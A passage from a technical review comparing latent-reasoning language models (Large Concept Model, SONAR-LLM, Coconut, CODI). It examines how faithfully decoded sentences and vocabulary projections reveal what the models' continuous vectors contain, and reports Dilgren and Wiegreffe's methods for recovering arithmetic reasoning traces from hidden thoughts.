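| Diffusion, two transformers (later scaled up) | 0.265 | 0.261 | −0.004 | 75.4% |
| Quantised, trained on distance | 0.279 | 0.283 | +0.004 | 77.2% |
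| Quantised, trained to pick codebook entries | 0.270 | 0.282 | +0.012 | 75.0% |

Qiu and colleagues' figures for one set of captions give a rough baseline for these distances. They imply that always guessing the average SONAR vector would miss by about 0.22, and that two captions picked at random would be about 0.31 apart. The diffusion models' predictions are further from the true sentence than a constant guess would be on those captions, though web text may vary more than captions. This is less damning than it sounds, because a model that predicts one plausible continuation will often predict a different one from the author's, which increases the distance.

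Contrastive accuracy allows for this a little better, but about a quarter of the unrelated sentences in the batch were still closer to the diffusion models' predictions than the true sentence was. On another measure, a prediction's highest similarity to any preceding sentence was 1.6 to 2.3 times the true continuation's across all models and test sets. Much of what a reader decodes is therefore close to a paraphrase of an earlier sentence.

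The change between the two distances matters most for judging how far to trust the decoded sentences. Barrault and colleagues read a larger change as a sign that the predictions lie further outside the range of real sentence vectors. For regression, the change is between +0.054 and +0.060 on all four test sets. Regression's advantage in distance disappears once its vectors are decoded into words and re-encoded, which fits the explanation that it predicts averages of several sentences.

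The diffusion models look much better, with changes between −0.013 and zero. But the test is weaker than it appears, because both distances run to the true sentence and neither runs from the prediction to its own decoded text. Write *v* for the prediction, *t* for the true vector and *r* for the re-encoded text. The triangle inequality gives

‖*r* − *v*‖ ≥ | ‖*r* − *t*‖ − ‖*v* − *t*‖ |

so the change sets only a minimum on how far decoding moved the vector. For regression on web text the minimum is 0.057, about a fifth of the length that Qiu and colleagues measured for a typical SONAR vector. For the larger diffusion design it is 0.004, and the true shift could be anywhere between that and 0.526, the sum of the two distances. A prediction and its decoded text could sit on opposite sides of the true sentence and produce a change of zero. Reporting ‖*r* − *v*‖ itself would have settled the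 matter, but it is not among the paper's measures.

Decoding can also shift the predictions of diffusion models considerably. In a separate experiment, Barrault and colleagues varied the noise schedule, which determines how much of the training happens at each noise level. The schedule that spread training most evenly was best at singling out the right sentence, with a contrastive accuracy of 80.3% on web text. Its predictions were 0.307 from the true vector before decoding and 0.265 after, so decoding moved them by at least 0.042, and they ended up closer to the true vector. This is the largest shift that can be shown for any of the diffusion schedules. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the default schedule, for which decoding barely changes the distance to the true vector.

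### An illustration: one digit in a fluent sentence

We can learn little from these averages about small, consequential errors. As an illustration with invented sentences and distances, suppose the right next sentence is "The clinic gave her 15 milligrams twice a day" and the same sentence with "50" in place of "15" has a vector 0.04 away. The model's prediction misses by 0.024 in exactly that direction, which is less than a tenth of a typical vector's length. The prediction is now closer to the wrong sentence, and the decoder writes "50".

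The output is grammatical and on topic. BLEU counts one changed word, as it would for a harmless synonym, and a general similarity score would probably barely change. Re-encoding the output doesn't help much either, because the round trip looks excellent, with the vector for the "50" sentence only 0.016 from the prediction.

The transformer continues from the prediction itself, which lies between the two doses. A later sentence might put the daily total at 30 milligrams, which contradicts the decoded dose but agrees with what the vector was derived from. A prediction could likewise fall between "The valve was not open" and "The valve was open" if the encoder puts those two sentences close together.

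Only testing can show whether SONAR's vectors for a given pair are this close. Duquenne and colleagues' search test, whose decoys included changed numbers, had an error rate of about 15% across 200 languages, though the rate for English is probably lower. Numerical text was also among the most fragile in the noise study. Both results point to the kind of error in the illustration.

### Catching errors by encoding twice

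A reader of the Large Concept Model's output has no original sentence to compare it with, but can encode the decoded text again and check whether the same vector comes back. Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, built an error detector on this idea, using the consistency between successive rounds of encoding and decoding. They found that particular dimensions of SONAR's vectors are sensitive to perturbations and can signal that decoding has gone wrong. In their abstract they call the detector accurate but give no error rate, so it is hard to say how many bad sentences it misses or how many good ones it flags. They also explored changing those dimensions to repair the errors.

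Checking a decoded sentence requires comparing its encoding with the vector that the transformer produced. Further rounds of decoding and encoding are less informative because they start from the vector of a real sentence, so they will tend to agree with each other whether or not that sentence matched the prediction.

A detector of this kind can catch a mismatch only if the encoder places the decoded sentence measurably far from the prediction. It would miss the invented dose because the encoder places the two sentences so close together. An encoder that separates similar sentences better, such as Omnilingual SONAR, should help, but the published Large Concept Model uses the older vectors.

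### Sending the decoded text back to the model

A more direct test of whether the words capture what the model uses is to decode a predicted sentence vector, encode the text again, and replace the original vector with the new one. If the model continues as it would have done, the sentence contained everything that mattered for the next step. If it continues differently, something in the original vector affected the model but was missing from the decoded sentence.

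Running this test on the Large Concept Model would require giving both runs the same random start and comparing any difference between them with the ordinary variation between starts. A different continuation would not show what information was lost, because the model trained on vectors of real sentences and re-encoding might simply give it a cleaner input. Barrault and colleagues re-encode decoded sentences to score them, but they do not report feeding the re-encoded vectors back to the model.

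In the closest published experiment, *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, GPT-2, to solve problems by predicting a vector for each reasoning step. They used their own sentence vectors instead of SONAR's and ran the trained model in two modes. In one, the model decodes each predicted vector into a sentence and encodes that sentence before continuing. In the other, it passes the predicted vector straight on, as the Large Concept Model does.

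They tried several kinds of vector. A "semantic" vector encodes one reasoning step by itself and is the nearest equivalent to SONAR's. A "contextual" vector comes from the question and the earlier steps, and its training rewards predicting the step that follows. A third version pulls contextual vectors towards semantic ones, and a fourth takes semantic vectors as input and predicts contextual ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers when the model goes through text, then when it passes the vector on:

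| Vectors | Logic (ProsQA) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Maths (GSM8K) | Planning (Blocksworld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual, pulled towards semantic | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |
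| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |

Passing the vector on without going through text did better in eight of the sixteen comparisons and worse in the other eight. Hwang and colleagues stress that the gaps are narrow, at 3.3 points on common sense and 0.7 on maths. Those figures compare the best result in each mode, even where the two come from different kinds of vector, and the best maths scores in their results differ by two points, not 0.7. Within one kind of vector, the gap is sometimes much larger. On maths, skipping the text lowered scores by 9.3 points with semantic vectors and by 11 with the mixed version.

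The semantic row is the most useful for understanding the Large Concept Model. When Hwang and colleagues encoded and decoded real maths steps with these vectors, 98.5% came back word for word, a higher rate than SONAR's. But the model was much less accurate when it continued from its own predicted vectors than when it continued from the text they decoded to, so the vectors and the text were not interchangeable.

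On logic, by contrast, all four versions did slightly better without going through text, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The vectors may have held useful information that the sentence lost, such as several possibilities at once, which is how Hwang and colleagues explain why logic puzzles suit vectors. A difference this small could also be due to chance.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure for this purpose. A model may get the same score in two modes while solving different problems, or reach the same answer through different steps. A stricter test would compare the next step predicted in each mode, problem by problem.

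Hwang and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors with a probability of 50%. Performance fell faster on maths than on common sense, and the mode that went through text held up better on both. They attribute the text mode's advantage to the conversion into words, which filters out small numerical disturbances because the model can only output sequences of tokens. Without this conversion, small deviations can persist and grow from one step to the next. The same filtering makes the text an incomplete record, because a disturbance too small to change a word still remains in the input to every later step when the model skips the text.

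Their decoded steps were readable but less rigorous than ordinary written reasoning. GPT-4o graded the steps on five qualities and mostly gave scores above 3 out of 5, lower than for the chains of a model trained to reason in words. Soundness was the main weakness. They also used the same sentence decoder on the hidden states of intermediate layers, with a tool they call SentenceLens. On one question, layer 19 of 36 decoded to a general remark about eating and energy, layer 22 to one about hunger motivating behaviour, and the last layer to a specific inference about what a hungry person is doing. The decoder learned to turn sentence vectors into sentences and would produce some sentence at any layer, even when the progression looks sensible, as it does here. The objection to trusting fluent output from SONAR's decoder therefore applies at least as strongly to these readings.

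### Training through the decoder

The Large Concept Model's training penalises distance between vectors, and the words come in only afterwards. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, kept SONAR's vectors but changed what counts as an error. Their transformer predicts one vector for the next sentence. The frozen SONAR decoder then estimates the probability of each token in the true sentence, given the predicted vector and the true tokens before it, and the training loss adds up the shortfalls:

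loss = −Σ log p(token *i* | predicted vector, tokens before *i*)

The gradient passes back through the frozen decoder into the transformer, so training now penalizes a vector that is close to the right one but decodes to the wrong number.

This also changes what happens when a text could continue in several ways. Regression averages the possible next sentences, while the new loss favours a vector from which the decoder would write each of them about as often as it really follows, if such a vector exists. One decoded sentence would then be just one sample of the possible continuations. But a person could check how likely the alternatives were, because the decoder gives a probability for any candidate sentence, a score the diffusion version lacks.

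Dragunov and colleagues trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o grade 512 continuations. At their 900-million-parameter configuration the scores were:

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
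| Large Concept Model, regression | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In a test of larger models on one-sentence news summaries from the XSum dataset, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, against 12.0 for diffusion and 20.2 for a token model. On the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the scores were 15.5, 10.1 and 19.3. Differences in scale and data may explain part of the gap between SONAR-LLM and diffusion. In Barrault and colleagues' comparison, which used 1.6 billion parameters and much more text, the diffusion models' stories were nearly as coherent as a token model's.

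Better text is not evidence that the text matches the vector. The loss is low for any vector from which the decoder would write the right sentence, even if the encoder would give that sentence a different vector. A reader of the decoded text couldn't see the difference. Dragunov and colleagues evaluate the generated text and its likelihood, so their results don't show how close the two vectors are. The stopping rule suggests that predictions can land close to the encoder's vectors. Generation stops when the predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the encoded sentence "End of sequence.", or after 32 sentences. But "End of sequence." is very short and appears in every training document.

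Hwang and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for caution. They trained their model through a frozen decoder, as SONAR-LLM does, and added a second loss, which SONAR-LLM lacks, to pull each prediction towards the encoder's vector. The model still scored 9.3 points lower on maths with its semantic vectors when it skipped the text.

SONAR-LLM also struggled with numbers. Dragunov and colleagues further trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model to retrieve an exact number hidden in a long text. With the decoder frozen, it returned the right number 21.6% of the time. When they trained the decoder too, accuracy rose to 41%, while summaries did not improve significantly. Some of the failures evidently came from decoding the vectors into words, but the transformer adapted at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how many.

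A frozen decoder learned to interpret the vectors from translated sentences, before the transformer existed. If the decoder is instead trained with the transformer, the two can develop their own use of the vectors, and SONAR's original encoder and decoder would no longer provide an independent check. Even with this training, the model got the number wrong in 59% of cases.

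## How Coconut reasons in hidden states and what its authors read from them

Coconut has no counterpart to SONAR's decoder, since no network is trained to turn its continuous thoughts into words. These thoughts are hidden states of GPT-2, an ordinary language model. Hao and colleagues read them using two improvised methods and concluded that the model explores several lines of reasoning at once.

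### The loop

Coconut feeds its last hidden state back without first converting it to a token. With *e* for the embedding lookup, the difference is:

written reasoning: next input = *e*(token picked from softmax(*W h*))

Coconut: next input = *h*

Coconut can use a hidden state in place of a token embedding because both have the same length, 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The last hidden state has also passed through the model's final normalisation layer, which keeps its numbers small enough to serve as input. These 768 numbers can pass far more information to the next step than a token can, since a token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries carries at most 16 bits.

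Coconut reasons this way only between two markers. Hao and colleagues insert a start marker straight after the question, and the hidden state at the marker's position becomes the first thought, *h*₁. The model then runs again with *h*₁ added to its input, and repeats:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = last hidden state of Transformer([question, start marker, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ])

After an end marker, the model switches back to words and writes its answer. Each pass takes in the whole question and the earlier thoughts, so no single thought has to hold the full state of the problem.

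Hao and colleagues tried two ways of deciding when Coconut should stop producing latent thoughts. One used a small trained classifier to end them when the model was ready, and the other always used the same number. Both worked about equally well, so they fixed the number at six for each of their three tasks. The length of a written chain of thought shows how many steps the model took, but Coconut uses six latent thoughts whether a problem needs two steps or five.

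Hao and colleagues treat softmax(*W h*) between the markers as a probe rather than a prediction, because no token comes next and training never compares the scores with real text.

This probe is better justified for GPT-2 than for most models, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score output tokens. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that the projection therefore works as a measure of similarity between a thought and each token in the vocabulary. A high score for "30" means that the thought points in roughly the same direction as the embedding the model would have received as input had it written "30".

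### What the training rewards

Hao and colleagues could not train Coconut on questions and answers alone. Models that had to reason entirely in hidden states from the start did no better than models that answered without reasoning. So the researchers started with written solutions and replaced the written steps with hidden states in stages, a method they adapted from earlier work on shortening chains of thought.

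ProsQA, the logic dataset built for the paper, illustrates this training. One problem lists a few dozen rules about invented categories, and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The written solution is "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus." In the initial stage, the model learns to write this solution and then the answer. In the next stage, one continuous thought replaces "Tom is a terpus", and the model writes the rest. In the stage after that, two thoughts replace the first two sentences. By the last stage, the model produces only thoughts and the answer.

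Hao and colleagues mask the loss on the question and the thoughts, so it covers only the remaining text. The first thought therefore doesn't have to contain "Tom is a terpus". It is trained only to make the later text more likely, and the error signal passes back to it through every thought that follows. Hao and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, since the model may find a better representation than human language.

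A thought that helps the model write "Every terpus is a brimpus" probably has something to do with terpuses, and the written solutions tie the early thoughts to human steps. But the thought might already hold "brimpus", a mixture of categories, or something without a name. Training also stops using the written steps fairly early. In the schedule for arithmetic, the model spends 6 of its 50 epochs (passes through the data) on full written solutions and 3 on each of the next three stages, then trains without written steps until the end. That leaves 35 epochs in which only the answer shapes the thoughts, though the final model may have had fewer because Hao and colleagues keep the version that does best on validation problems.

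The thoughts also don't correspond one to one with written steps. For arithmetic, two thoughts replace each of the first three steps, and the final training stage deletes any remaining steps, so the model still has only six thoughts for a five-step problem. In ProsQA, one thought replaces one step, but the model always gets six thoughts, while the shortest solution averages 3.8 steps. For Tom's problem, at least three of the six thoughts replace no written step.

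### Accuracy on three small tasks

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on two logic datasets, ProntoQA and ProsQA, where a guess is right half the time. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's token count includes its six thoughts.

| GPT-2 model | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
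|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |

On arithmetic, Coconut scores twice as high as the model that doesn't reason but well below written reasoning. On ProsQA it beats written reasoning by almost 20 points. It is also faster than written reasoning, taking 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem against 0.26, and 0.15 against 0.47 on ProsQA.

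Excluding the six thoughts, Coconut's token counts are 2.2, 3.0 and 8.2, exactly the same as in the first row. The finished model writes no more than one that never reasoned, so in normal use a person sees only the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their own GPT-2 versions and got similar figures for Coconut: 33.1% on GSM8k, 99.0% on ProntoQA and 98.0% on ProsQA. The results are therefore reproducible, at least at this size. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the gains shrink in larger models. On GSM8k:

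| Model | Tested by | No reasoning | Coconut | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Hao and colleagues | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 30.1% | 35.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hao and colleagues | 26.0% | 31.7% | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | Hao and colleagues | 42.2% | 43.6% | not given |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Hao and colleagues trained the two larger Llama models for fewer epochs, with one thought per step instead of two. An earlier study had also reported 45.3% for Coconut on the 1B model, almost ten points above Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result. Hao and colleagues suggest that the switch to hidden states is harder for large models because they have had so much training on language. Adding more thoughts doesn't always help. GPT-2's arithmetic improved as thoughts per step rose from zero to two, but with three it got slightly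 worse and training became unstable.

Coconut's lead on ProsQA also depends on the small model being bad at writing out its reasoning. With Llama 3.2 1B, Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 95.2% from written reasoning and 97.6% from Coconut. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got 98.3% and 100% with SmolLM2, a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The Coconut paper's own ablations (runs with the thoughts removed or replaced) also make it less certain that the thoughts themselves produce Coconut's gains.

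### First reading: ending the thoughts early

ProsQA problems require search. In one example, Tom is a terpus and a dumpus. No rule starts from dumpus, but a terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus. Fompus and lorpus don't lead to the answer, lempus. Gerpus leads there by a detour, and brimpus leads there directly. A solver that commits to one category at a time can reach a dead end. Breadth-first search avoids this by listing everything one step from Tom, then everything two steps away, until it reaches one of the two options in the question. An average ProsQA problem has 23 names and categories joined by 36 rules.

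To find out what Coconut was doing at each step, Hao and colleagues inserted the end marker early, which made the model continue in words. If it is stopped after one thought, for example, it has to write out the reasoning from the second step, and the researchers can look at the probability it assigns to each possible next category. A made-up category name such as "lempus" takes several tokens, so they multiplied the token probabilities to get the probability of the whole word. They treat this as the model's estimate of how promising the category is.

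Hao and colleagues' main example is a question about someone called Alex. GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning reached a dead end and invented a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus", to get out. When Coconut was stopped after one thought, it wrote a path to an irrelevant category, but after two thoughts it solved the problem. Hao and colleagues explain the difference by the probabilities of the categories after each thought. After one thought the most likely category was "lempus", at 0.33, with the rest of the probability spread over others, including "grimpus". After two thoughts the most likely was "rorpus", at 0.87. Rorpus follows from grimpus, not from lempus, so a model that had committed to lempus could not have reached it. They conclude that the first thought kept several options open and the second eliminated most of them, as a breadth-first search would.

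They also took two measurements over the whole test set. After the first thought, the three most likely categories together had noticeably more probability than the most likely one alone, and this difference was smaller after the second thought. The probabilities were also more accurate for categories near the end of a chain of rules than for those many steps away from it. (The text measures this distance by the shortest path to the end of a chain, but one caption gives the longest, so it is unclear which they used.) They argue that putting off a decision helps because the options are easier to judge closer to the end.

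The end marker comes after the thoughts, so the probe can't alter them. The run that stops after two thoughts therefore contains the same first thought as the run that stops after one. But the probabilities come from the model after it has returned to words, when it can use the question and its rules again. It could work out some or all of Alex's options at that point, whatever the thought contained. The probe shows what the model would write if interrupted, but not necessarily what the thought contains.

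Any language model that is unsure of its next word spreads probability over several words, and a written chain of thought picks each word from such a spread. Coconut differs in passing the hidden state on without choosing a word. The move from "lempus" to "rorpus" is better evidence that it tracks several candidates, since it shows that the model was not committed to its early favourite. But a model that simply made a better guess with one more pass, without tracking a set of candidates, could produce the same two figures.

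Hao and colleagues also scored the reasoning itself, but their scoring method favours latent thoughts over written steps. When Coconut writes only the last part of a path, they count the path as correct if some valid beginning exists. When it writes only the answer, they can check the answer but not the path. The share of invented rules and wrong destinations fell as they allowed more thoughts, partly because a model that writes fewer steps has fewer chances to write a false one.

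The model they probed this way was probably not the one they scored for accuracy. The instructions in facebookresearch's *Coconut*, the code published with the paper, include a setting that mixes problems from other training stages into the current one. The setting is 0 for "standard" experiments and 0.3 for the "analysis" experiment. The mixing presumably keeps the model from forgetting how to continue in words from any point during the long final stage. If so, the search tree describes a model trained to switch to words at any point, and the standard Coconut may behave differently.

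Several members of the Coconut team have since studied why such a search might arise. In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer transformer that has to decide which points of a graph it can reach. One quantity in the model measures how strongly it favours the links leading out of its current position, and they show, under mild assumptions, that this quantity stays bounded during training. Roughly, if it could grow without limit, the softmax would give all its weight to a single link. Because it stays bounded, several links keep some weight and the next thought blends them. This shows how a thought could hold several paths, though in a model far simpler than a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text.

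Hao and colleagues last revised their paper on 25 August 2026 and still describe the tree search as "a fundamental mechanism" behind Coconut's improvement with more thoughts. In the abstract of the 2025 workshop version, they wrote that Coconut does better on logic tasks that need substantial backtracking. The revised abstract has "search" instead of "backtracking". By the time of the revision, Dilgren and Wiegreffe, as well as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, had tested the search claim and disputed it for fine-tuned models like this one.

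### Second reading: projecting a thought onto words

For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues multiplied the first thought by the output matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. They report that these "often" correspond to possible intermediate values in the calculation, and they give one word problem as an example. Training never compared that thought with a number, so if the thought resembles the embedding of a correct subtotal, the model has probably computed the subtotal.

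This method reads only the thought. The model can't consult the question afterwards, so the objection to the early-stopping probe doesn't apply. But the method reads one position and returns separate tokens, so it can return a subtotal but not an equation such as "12/4=3". It also can't return an invented category whose name takes several tokens, which may be why the paper uses the other method for logic.

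A thought can also project to a correct intermediate value that the model did not compute. One GSM8k problem in the paper concerns John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches, lets it grow half an inch a month and cuts it again at 4 inches, paying $100 each time. The solution steps are 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3 and 100×3=300. If the first thought projected to "2" and "4", both would be correct intermediate values, but the model could have copied them from the question. A "3" would be more informative. Judging the readings properly requires knowing how often the tokens match across many problems and how often they would match by accident. Hao and colleagues report neither rate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the evidence in this and similar papers as limited case studies, and they went on to search for complete solutions across a whole test set.

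### Whether the thoughts are undecodable

Coconut has no trained decoder, but its thoughts can be partly read. The output matrix sometimes turns a thought into a recognisable subtotal, and if the model is interrupted while reasoning in hidden states, it continues in words.

Readers can check the Large Concept Model's sentences by encoding them again, but they can't check either reading of a Coconut thought this way, because no encoder turns "the subtotal is 30" back into a thought. The closest substitute is the embedding of the token "30", and the thought differs from it in ways that the list of tokens doesn't show. But a list that goes from a plausible number to fragments of words at least looks unreliable when it is, whereas SONAR's decoder writes a fluent sentence for almost any vector.

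## Recovering reasoning steps from continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in the thoughts of Coconut and a second latent reasoning model, CODI. They built each model on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They searched only the thoughts from arithmetic problems, because their models hardly ever needed the thoughts to solve the logic puzzles.

### CODI

CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation), which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, produces six thoughts between two markers and then writes its answer, as Coconut does. Coconut's training replaces written steps in stages, whereas CODI trains one model in two modes at the same time. As a teacher, the model writes out the solution and the answer. As a student, it produces only thoughts and the answer, and an extra loss pulls its hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's. The model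 should therefore be in roughly the same state after six thoughts as after a full written solution. The training does not assign particular steps to particular thoughts.

CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before using it as the next input. Vocabulary projection is applied to the state before this change, so the projected state is one step further from the model's actual input than in Coconut. On GSM8k, CODI solved 42.2% of problems with GPT-2 and 56.0% with Llama, well ahead of Coconut and close to written reasoning.

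### Searching backwards from the answer

The GSM8k problems come with gold reasoning traces written as short equations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed problems without a usable trace, leaving 1,194 test problems. Since most can be solved in more than one way, they added alternative solutions from another dataset, which gave a median of five valid traces per problem.

They projected each thought onto the vocabulary and kept its ten highest-scoring tokens. Working backward from the end of the solution, they first checked that the correct answer was among the top ten tokens where the model writes its answer, then looked through the earlier thoughts for the numbers that the last equation combines. If one of those numbers was itself the result of an earlier equation, they looked for that equation's numbers in still earlier thoughts. A trace counted as found only if every number appeared and each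 result came after the numbers that produced it.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and its thoughts projected as follows:

| State | Relevant tokens, with their rank | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
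| First thought | 3 (second), 10 (third) | Numbers for the first step |
| Second thought | 30 (first) | 10 × 3 |
| Third thought | "whereas" (third), "plus" (tenth) | Unclear |
| Fourth thought | 5 (second), 8 (third) | Numbers for the second step |
| Fifth thought | 40 (first) | 5 × 8 |
| Sixth thought | 30 (second) | The first result again |
| State after the sixth thought | 70 (first) | 30 + 40 |

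The search goes from 70 back to 40 and 30, then from 40 to 5 and 8, and from 30 to 3 and 10. All of these numbers appear, in the right order. The tokens look like a worked solution without the operators. Dilgren and Wiegreffe left operators out of the search because they found that the thoughts rarely project to them, so the "plus" may not represent the final addition.

The last row shows the state the model produces after its sixth thought. Unlike the states in the other rows, it is never fed back, because the next input is the end marker. Later positions can still use the hidden states in the layers below it.

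### How often the search succeeds

The success rate depends heavily on which numbers the search has to find in the thoughts. The figures below are for problems that the models answered correctly:

| What counts as a match | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| The original gold trace | 54% | not given |
| Any known valid trace | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any known valid trace, taking numbers from the question if needed | 93% | 65–71% |

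Coconut on GPT-2 often repeats the question's numbers in its thoughts, as it did with Carmen's. The thoughts of the other three generally hold only the results. In a problem about yogurt, for example, CODI on GPT-2 had 60 as the top token of its first thought and 15 as the top token of its third, both correct intermediate results. It doesn't need to copy the question's numbers into its thoughts because it has access to the question on every pass. Shen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a case study, where the thoughts held the results and the numbers being combined were among the question tokens the model attended to most.

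An earlier workshop version of the study covered only the GPT-2 models and reported a range of 71–93% for the most lenient match. Adding the Llama models lowered the minimum to 65%.

Because the search can use the numbers in the question, it only has to find the intermediate results. A one-step problem has none, so any correct answer counts as a match, and a two-step problem has one. Coconut on GPT-2 solved only about 400 of the 1,194 problems, so the 93% figure covers about a third of the test set, presumably the easier third.

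To measure how often the search would succeed by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five random traces from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases, so ten tokens per thought are too few to contain just any solution. This control may still favor the gold traces, because a trace from another problem seldom uses the numbers in the question, while the gold trace does. A wrong calculation on the same numbers would be a stricter control.

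On problems that the models got wrong, the search still found a valid trace 24–36% of the time. In one, the model had to find how much money Bailey started with, given that she received $5 a week for 8 weeks and ended up with $100. Coconut's second thought projected to 40, the correct total for the 8 weeks. At the answer position, 140 ranked first and the correct answer, 60, ranked sixth. The model had apparently added the 40 to the 100 instead of subtracting it. This counts as a success for the search because the correct solution is present, even though the incorrect one is stronger. Someone reading only the top token of each thought would have seen where this answer went wrong.

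### Longer problems and missed solutions

The search succeeds less often as solutions get longer. Its success rate falls from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2. Some decline is inevitable, because a five-step solution has four intermediate results and the search fails if it misses any of them. But if each were as easy to find as the single intermediate result in a two-step problem, the five-step rates would be about 96% and 52%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the drop to a limit on how long a chain these models can maintain.

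They also looked at correct answers for which the search had failed, and found three causes. First, the model may use a valid solution that is missing from the list. For a problem about crabs, the gold trace has four steps and passes through 76. Coconut's thoughts contained 36, 46 and the answer, 122, but not 76, and the model seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 in one step. Second, the notation may differ, as when the gold trace writes 30% as 30/100 and the model's thought projects only to "30". Third, part of the solution may be missing. In a recycling problem, one thought should have contained 21, but the list contained 210 and 2100.

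Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their rates are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. The search can miss solutions, which would make the rates too low, but it can also count false matches. Vocabulary projection returns single tokens, so they represent a number that takes several tokens by its first non-zero integer token. A "5" in a thought therefore counts as a match for 0.5. A more fundamental problem is that a thought can contain a number the model never uses.

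### Forward chaining

Backtracking needs a known solution, which a person reading a model's thoughts would not normally have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore devised a second method, forward chaining, to try to work out the steps from the thoughts and the question alone.

For each thought, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It lists every way of reaching that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers, which may come from the question, from earlier results or from a nearby earlier thought. This usually gives several candidates, so the method tests each one three times by changing one number in the question, running the model again and checking whether the thought's top number changes as the candidate predicts. Finally, it works back from the answer and links the remaining steps into a full trace.

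One of their examples involves CODI on Llama. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question is how many that is. The third thought's top number was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, from 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the numbers separates the two:

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number in the third thought |
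|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The sensible candidate passed all three of its tests, and the other passed one of three. The loosest standard that Dilgren and Wiegreffe apply requires passing only a third of the tests, so the wrong formula would have counted as verified under it. The method then found 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, completing the gold trace.

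In the altered run with 6 in place of 5, the medals should add up to 38, but the fifth thought's top number was 40 and the model answered 400. With 21 in place of 22, the fifth thought had the correct total, 37, but the model answered 367 instead of 370. The first wrong answer could be predicted from the fifth thought. In the second run the fifth thought was correct, so the mistake seems to have come afterward, in the final multiplication. These are only two runs, but both results are what one would expect if the reading were faithful.

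Dilgren and Wiegreffe could apply the method to only 460 problems, because every number had to be a single token and no two numbers in a problem could be the same. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of the three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

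They suggest that the model skips steps when it gets a problem wrong, and that a readable trace could be a sign that an answer is correct. There may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Verification relies on the model solving the altered problem correctly, and a model that failed the original will often fail its variants too. The number in the thought then doesn't match the prediction, even if it was read accurately. Either way, a missing trace could still be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the reasoning had become unreadable.

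The results also depend on the model. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama changed the rate by at most 8 points for CODI but lowered it by up to 49 points for Coconut. This may be because Coconut on Llama relied on its thoughts less than the other three models did in the early-stopping runs, so its thoughts may have contained less of the solution. The abstract reports verified traces for a majority of correct predictions, but the discussion of the results reports them for "nearly a majority".

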